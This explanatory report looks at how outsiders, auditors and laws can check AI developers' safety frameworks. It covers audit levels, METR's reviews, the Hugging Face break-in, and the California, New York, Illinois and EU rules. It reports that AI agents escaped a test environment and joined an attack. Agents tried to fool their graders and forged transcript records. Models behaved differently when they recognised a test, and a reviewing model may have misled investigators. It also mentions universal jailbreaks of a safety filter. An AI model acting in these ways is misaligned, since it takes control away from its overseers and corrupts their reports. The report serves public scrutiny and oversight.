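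The argument resumed in July, after two newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. This was a fair question about the newer models, but the incident could not show what GPT-5.3-Codex had been able to do in February.

Critics also asked whether the July models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework called for a halt to development. One route to that rating requires exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Johnston said a plain reading pointed to Critical, but conceded that the flaws used in the breach might not have been severe enough. The other route, which does not include that phrase, requires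 a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Critics could have relied on this route instead, but they would have had to show that the attack was new and the target well protected.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the Critical standard, and promised a technical report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, treated the break-in as separate from the evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, 11 days before the public learned of it. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security requirements, while a significant number of its other workloads remained paused. OpenAI did not say when each part stopped and restarted, so outsiders could not tell whether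 it had halted development as the framework required.

### Testing a released model

Independent researchers can test a publicly available model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. If a company claims that its model cannot do something dangerous and a researcher gets the public version to do it, the company was wrong. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the company was right.

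Outsiders' tests may underestimate a model's abilities because the model may refuse tasks it could do. When OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes to avoid this error. An outsider who gets a refusal learns that the safeguards worked, but not what the model could do without them. OpenAI also sent some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, so a researcher testing GPT-5.3-Codex for dangerous skills might have received that model's answers instead.

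Researchers also cannot repeat all of OpenAI's tests. CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can exploit known types of flaws in web applications, is public, but OpenAI built its Cyber Range, a set of simulated network attacks, for its own use. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of the Cyber Range scenarios, against 53 per cent for the previous Codex model. Outsiders would need OpenAI's scenarios to reproduce those figures.

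Breaking a safeguard does not necessarily show that a company broke its framework. Before the release, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the filter that screens cybersecurity requests and found six "universal jailbreaks" that each defeated it on all six test requests. OpenAI judged that these were no reason to stop the release, given its other safeguards, and said it would fix them. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a researcher who found a seventh jailbreak would have shown a weakness in the filter but not a breach of the framework. If OpenAI had promised that no expert would find a universal jailbreak in fewer than 500 hours, a researcher who found one in 50 could have shown that OpenAI broke its promise.

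Many of the most important clauses concern models that the public cannot use. The safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute applied to use inside OpenAI, so outside researchers cannot observe them. The public knows about some failures in internal use only because OpenAI reported them in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company wrote that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

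## What reviewers with inside access can check

A reviewer with inside access to an AI company can read unpublished test results, question staff and run models that customers never see. How much she learns depends largely on how long she stays and what the company agrees to show her.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how far readers can rely on a review done with inside access. At the first of its four AI Assurance Levels, the reviewer takes much of what the company says on trust, and at the fourth, the reviewer tries to rule out deliberate deception. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

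| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
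| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
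| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

After three weeks at the first level, a reviewer might report that she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, she would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and confirm that the model she tested is the one on sale.

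The third level adds a continuous check on how the company uses its computing power. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and its declared projects account for 70. The auditor must establish whether the other 30 were unused or went to training an undeclared model. This works only if she can trust the logs, so the fourth level calls for records that the company cannot alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues based that level partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

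In January 2026 they thought the first level was achievable, the second could be reached by the middle of the year, and the other two could not be reached before 2027. They recommended the first as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A first-level review resembles a short announced factory audit. The company knows when the reviewers are coming and supplies most of the documents, and the reviewers have little chance of finding what it wants to hide. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. A factory auditor can at least push on a fire exit door to check that it opens, but a first-level reviewer who reads that a company monitors its internal models has no equivalent way to watch the monitoring happen. However, she has weeks instead of a day or two, and can run the same test hundreds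 of times with the filters switched off. She is therefore well placed to find a dangerous ability but poorly placed to tell whether the company follows its own policy.

A favourable review can also mislead because of its scope, as the social audits at Rana Plaza did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a company may submit its public model for review while its staff use a riskier one with wider permissions, or it may loosen a filter the day after the reviewers leave. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes materially, though the field has not agreed on what counts as a material change.

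Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted criteria for these audits are detailed enough yet, so even a fourth-level auditor may have nothing definite to compare her evidence with.

### Reviews of Anthropic

The first outside reviews of companies' risk assessments were close to the first level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the earliest. METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out. METR (2026) also had an unredacted copy when it reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

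The next review shows more clearly what inside access adds. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent.

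Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic went back to them before reporting this result. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which a reader of the published report could not have discovered. METR (2026) recorded the error as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the public text.

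METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also suggests that the survey may have nudged people towards reassuring answers, because its title and introduction said it would help rule a danger level in or out. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

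Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report when Anthropic published it.

METR has also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes as it works.

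### The Hugging Face investigation and government tests

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, examine what the agents had done. This table compares the terms of that investigation with those of METR's February review and a recent government test.

| Review | Who chose the scope | Who paid | What reviewers saw | What they published |
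|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | METR assessed one section of a report that Anthropic wrote | No fee, under METR's standard policy | An unpublished supplement, the survey questions and Anthropic's answers to queries | Two versions of the review, with no redactions, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication |
| METR on the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed seven questions | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models worth about $400,000 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files; talks with nine researchers | A long report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
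| UK AI Security Institute on hacking ability | The institute, which built the test | The institute, a government body | The models' attempts, with their safeguards off | A technical report with its own caveats |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for ways to fool the program they thought would grade them.

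METR could partly check whether OpenAI had given it everything relevant. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR's drafts noted the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much broader set. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Factory auditors make a similar check when they compare time cards with the gate register.

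The investigators also had to deal with at least 96 transcripts in which the agents had forged the record to show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

METR could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were effective and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs to include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. The August report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why, and it could not show whether OpenAI had kept to its safety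 framework.

In October, METR reported that reviewers given access to OpenAI had found gaps in its oversight of its internal agents.

Government testers usually ask whether a model can do something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists subjects including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and the models' influence on people.

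AISI built a simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps for a test published on 1 December 2026, and Britain's cyber security agency helped review the network's defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

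AISI gave many reasons for caution about this result, including that no human defenders were watching the network and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The runs are still strong evidence of what the models can do, and OpenAI did not design the test. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is not evidence of whether those safeguards work.

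### Following a procedure and limiting a risk

Reviewers may check whether a company followed a procedure or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a framework requires testers to spend 1,000 hours attacking a filter before release, reviewers can check the logs to see whether they did, and two competent reviewers should agree. Whether the model is then safe enough to release depends on how likely a determined attacker still is to succeed and how much harm he could do. Inside access helps a reviewer estimate both, but it doesn't settle how much risk the company or the public ought to accept.

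METR checked both the procedure and the risk in its review of the February Risk Report. It compared Anthropic's summary of the survey with the underlying answers and found that one had been miscounted. It also examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR marked this claim as uncertain, since AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. An auditor who checked only the procedure would have reported the miscounted answer but would have had no reason to question the argument about risk.

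Few companies define how much risk they would tolerate, as the SaferAI scores showed. Without a stated limit to compare the risk with, METR is giving an expert opinion when it agrees that a risk is "very low". Brundage and colleagues want companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A second-level auditor would verify most or all of a safety case. A safety case breaks a broad assurance into claims that a reviewer can test separately, though it does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

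### Models that recognise a test

A factory manager who knows the date of an audit can put soap at the sinks that morning. AI models can create a similar problem even when nobody tells them about the test, because they may infer from the task that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

Reviewers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that evidence may be getting less reliable. Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having a second model read its actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

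Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often each of six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

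All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The researchers attribute this to models often misjudging what the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick.

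A test score may therefore depend on how easily a model can guess the purpose of the test. Suppose a model guesses correctly in 80 per cent of attempts and makes the opposite guess in the rest. At the success rates above, its score would be

0.8 × 61.3 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 53.6 per cent.

If the proportions were reversed, the same model would score 30.5 per cent, assuming that the guess causes the difference. The study suggests this but does not prove it, and its test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

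Making tests more realistic helps for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that each generation of models is better at noticing made-up data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a test that seems real to one generation may not seem real to the next. Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce changed the user's apparent identity but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the effect harder to detect.

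Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that this would not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so a reviewer would want both tests and records of real use. The company alone holds most of those records, which is one of the stronger reasons for inside access.

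### Payment, publication and staff

METR takes no fee for these reviews, which removes the most obvious reason to please a client. It still depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models, so they can have some influence over it without paying. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR acknowledged, unusually for an auditor, that it knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgement calls in the drafting. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

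Brundage and colleagues expect a larger industry of paid auditors and want to limit conflicts of interest early. They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they examine and that payment not depend on the result. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that do not tie them to the companies they audit, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Some other professions treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that an AI audit firm might struggle to keep each client below that share.

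A reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its source of funding. Anthropic could veto METR's review, a much broader power than removing secrets. METR says it accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, and that it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. OpenAI's terms were closer to that. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. A statement at the top of METR's report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, so readers have METR's judgment of missing material they can't see themselves.

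Amodei has proposed a stronger right for evaluators working inside Anthropic. According to Krywko, they would be free to publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, which seems too strict, since a report might contain instructions for defeating a safeguard. But the company would presumably be the first to judge what counts as proprietary, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects those decisions to be political and commercial. She also calls embedding evaluators a recipe for "cultural capture", because people who share an office and social life with the staff may find it harder to criticise them.

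There may not be enough reviewers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team. Many people with the right expertise own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. On the Hugging Face investigation, three people had more than a thousand transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and was too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

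Reviewers also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in widening access for outside evaluators. A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes The Wall Street Journal's original report that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

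Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Both men feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from its work with METR.

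OpenAI denied this. It said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information. It also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing that information with an outside firm, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It mentioned another breach of trust that the researchers had not, but didn't say whether it had told them what that breach was.

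Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and would be less willing to admit evaluators if its staff leaked to them. But if employees do not know what they may say, they will probably say less, and an evaluator will not know what she missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements that specify what auditors may examine and include a quick way to settle disputes. An agreement that also specified what staff may tell an evaluator would at least have given both sides in this dispute written terms to cite.

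## When a voluntary promise can be enforced

A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise usually risks only its reputation. But it may be legally liable if a court treats the promise as a misleading statement or as a term of a contract. Legislators can also require a company to publish a policy and follow it, or to hire an outsider to check whether it did.

### Promises as misleading statements

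California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so a company can break the law without meaning to lie. The law doesn't require anyone to make promises about factories or AI models, but a company that makes false claims about its own conduct can be sued.

Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, used this law against Nike in 1998. Nike had answered its critics in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. It stated that workers making its products earned on average twice the local minimum wage, that the factories followed local law on pay, hours and safety, and that it guaranteed a "living wage". Kasky alleged that these statements were false. Part of the evidence was a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned from Ernst & Young, which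 found workers at a Vietnamese factory breathing toxic chemicals at levels far above the legal limit.

Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and that the Constitution protected them. Two lower courts agreed, but in May 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike, four to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers. The Constitution does not protect false commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in June 2003 without a ruling. Nike settled that September by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, so no court ever decided whether its statements matched conditions in the factories.

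The ruling still established that Californian courts can treat a company's statements about its suppliers much as they treat advertising. Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report from the public. In 2004 Californian voters narrowed the law so that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue. Kasky had claimed no such loss, so he could not bring the same case today, but the state's attorney general still could.

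California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the same law on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that models could not escape. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with material already public.

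In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company's response to the incident included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a way of identifying when agents depart from instructions, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. The point about other labs may persuade a judge that the state is treating OpenAI unfairly, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

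| | Kasky v. Nike | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A private citizen | The state's attorney general |
| Statements at issue | Pay, hours and safety in supplier factories | Monitoring and isolation of models under test |
| Evidence against the company | Includes a leaked audit | Includes OpenAI's own disclosures |
| Company's answer | The statements were protected speech | The state has singled out one company for an industry-wide problem |
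| Stage reached | Settled in 2003, with no ruling on whether the statements were true | Allegations only, with no ruling |

Vague wording helps a company in a case like this. American courts tend to dismiss general boasts as puffery, or talk that no sensible person would rely on. But a judge can check a claim to pay workers according to local law against the payroll. Nike's "living wage" would have been harder to test without an agreed figure. "Constant oversight" is a claim that someone could disprove with OpenAI's logs, whereas OpenAI could defend "robust" monitoring by producing experts who agreed with the description. Vagueness is at best a partial defence, because a general assurance can still mislead if it implies facts that are untrue.

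A 2024 EU directive addresses this problem, but only for environmental claims made to consumers. It tells member states to ban generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent performance. A company that advertises a future environmental goal must publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert check it regularly, which in effect makes the goal auditable. No comparable rule covers claims about factory labour or AI safety.

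The size of the penalty also matters. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. There are two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

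A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who saw them. Even so, the other remedies probably pose a greater risk to OpenAI. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state's second claim, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, does not depend on any promise. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If that claim succeeds, a developer that had published no framework could face the same kind of suit.

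Four non-profits filed a separate case the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws heavily on the companies' own warnings, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The non-profits argue that companies that admit to such dangers, and have no reliable way to control their models, must stop. Unlike the attorney general, they will have to show a loss of their own.

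In both cases, the plaintiff uses the company's own disclosures against it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* points out that California relies partly on incident reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. A company's lawyers may conclude, as Nike's apparently did, that it is safer to publish less, which is one reason to require publication by law.

### Promises in contracts

A supplier code gains legal force when the buyer puts it into the purchase contract. The buyer can then cancel orders or claim damages if the factory breaks the code. The workers the code is meant to protect usually cannot enforce it because they are not parties to the contract.

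Employees of Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh and several other countries sued in an American court, arguing that Walmart's code promised them that it would monitor the factories. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the argument in Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, finding that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised anybody that it would. The phrase "reserve the right", which companies still use in their codes, can therefore prevent workers from enforcing inspections in court. The Bangladesh Accord avoided the problem by making unions parties to the agreement, with a right to take brands to arbitration.

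AI developers have few contracts of this kind. The White House accord of September 2026 is not one, since it binds nobody. The closest example may be OpenAI's negotiations with California over its corporate restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the state had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". A state official is a stronger counterparty than the public, but that phrase would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI could weigh safety heavily, release a risky model anyway, and say it had kept its word.

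Business customers could ask for firmer terms when they buy access to AI models. The National Law Review advises them to negotiate for audit summaries and prompt notice of safety incidents. These terms are easy to check, because the customer can see whether a notice arrived within the agreed time. A large bank or hospital group might be able to insist on them, but a small firm probably could not.

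### The EU's rules for buyers

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes the buyer answerable for how it deals with its suppliers. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and cut it back in early 2026, before it applied to any company. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Member states have until July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

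Each company must have a due diligence policy that includes a code of conduct for itself, its subsidiaries and its business partners, and explains how the company applies the code and verifies compliance. Where the company finds actual or likely harm, it may have to seek contractual assurances that its suppliers will follow the code, and must then carry out appropriate checks. It may also have to change its own purchasing practices. A company that has relied on assurances therefore has a duty to check compliance, where it previously only reserved the right to do so.

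Companies may use independent third-party verification for these checks. The directive defines a verifier as an expert who is objective, completely independent of the company, free from conflicts of interest, experienced in human rights or environmental matters, and accountable for the quality of the work. Many current social audit firms might struggle to meet that definition, particularly if the company chooses and pays them. If the supplier is a small or medium-sized business, the buyer pays for the verification.

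Hiring a verifier does not by itself protect a company from liability, which is close to what Human Rights Watch wanted. But the 2026 changes removed the EU-wide right to sue that the original text created, so injured workers must rely on each country's law. National regulators can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Whether the verification rules improve on ordinary social audits will depend on how strictly those regulators interpret "appropriate" and "completely independent".

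### Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In all three states, these duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company still writes its own framework, but breaking it violates state law.

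California acted first, with SB 53, signed in September 2025. *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or that makes a prohibited misleading statement. Only the attorney general can sue. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

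*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to verify what they say. According to the report, California must decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be as it puts the law into effect. That choice is crucial because a company can hardly violate a framework with almost no specifics.

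The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous, shows how such a law might help. Under SB 53, a judge could decide what the framework's wording meant, but only if the attorney general brought a case. His November suit has no separate claim under SB 53, so it may not settle the question.

New York's law is the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights. The Illinois Act covers the same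 subjects but requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a framework of generalities.

All these laws allow a company to rewrite its framework. In New York and Illinois, it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, a looser deadline than the one Anthropic sets itself. A company could therefore weaken a rule it is about to break, though it would have to give its reasons in public.

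The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties.

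Signatories to the safety chapter must write a framework with measurable tiers of risk and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Unlike the American laws, the Code therefore sets common criteria that the companies did not write alone. But signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know a great deal that outsiders do not.

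| | What the developer must do | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish its own framework and follow it | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish its own framework and follow it | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish its own framework and follow it, from 2028 | Every year, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
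| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Meet legal duties, if it wishes by following the Code | No annual audit, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. A company might rationally pay it to release a model a week earlier. The laws probably depend more on the embarrassment of a public finding and the chance that it leads to other lawsuits.

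### What the Illinois auditor must judge

The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section contains most of the developer's duties, and they vary greatly in how easy they are to check:

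- The developer must publish a framework that covers the ten subjects, review it at least once a year and explain material changes. An auditor can settle most of this from documents and dates.
- The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The dates are easy to check, but the auditor may have to decide how much modification is substantial.
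- The developer must comply with its own framework. How hard this is to judge depends on what the company wrote.
- The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To test this thoroughly, the auditor would have to form her own view of the risk.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. She also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the rules. She does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or whether a model is safe to release.

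Suppose a framework promises a risk report every six months, and the company publishes one three days late. An auditor can confirm the breach from the dates, but she must still decide whether it is material. She would probably say no, and another auditor would probably agree. If the framework instead promises a pause while the company has a "significant" lead, two auditors could easily disagree about whether the company had kept its promise.

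Illinois's rules on auditor independence are firmer than those for most social audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else the next year. Polluting plants in Gujarat had the same powers under the old rules there, but could not use one firm for more than three years in a row. Illinois does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, and nobody rechecks a sample of the auditor's work.

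The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. However, it may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets but make it harder for anyone else to check how she reached her conclusions.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report, with redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and public safety. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Few social audits are this open. The company makes the redactions, but it must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

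Under the Act, the attorney general can seek penalties if a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A bad audit report does not itself lead to a fine, but the auditor's findings would be strong evidence of a breach. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

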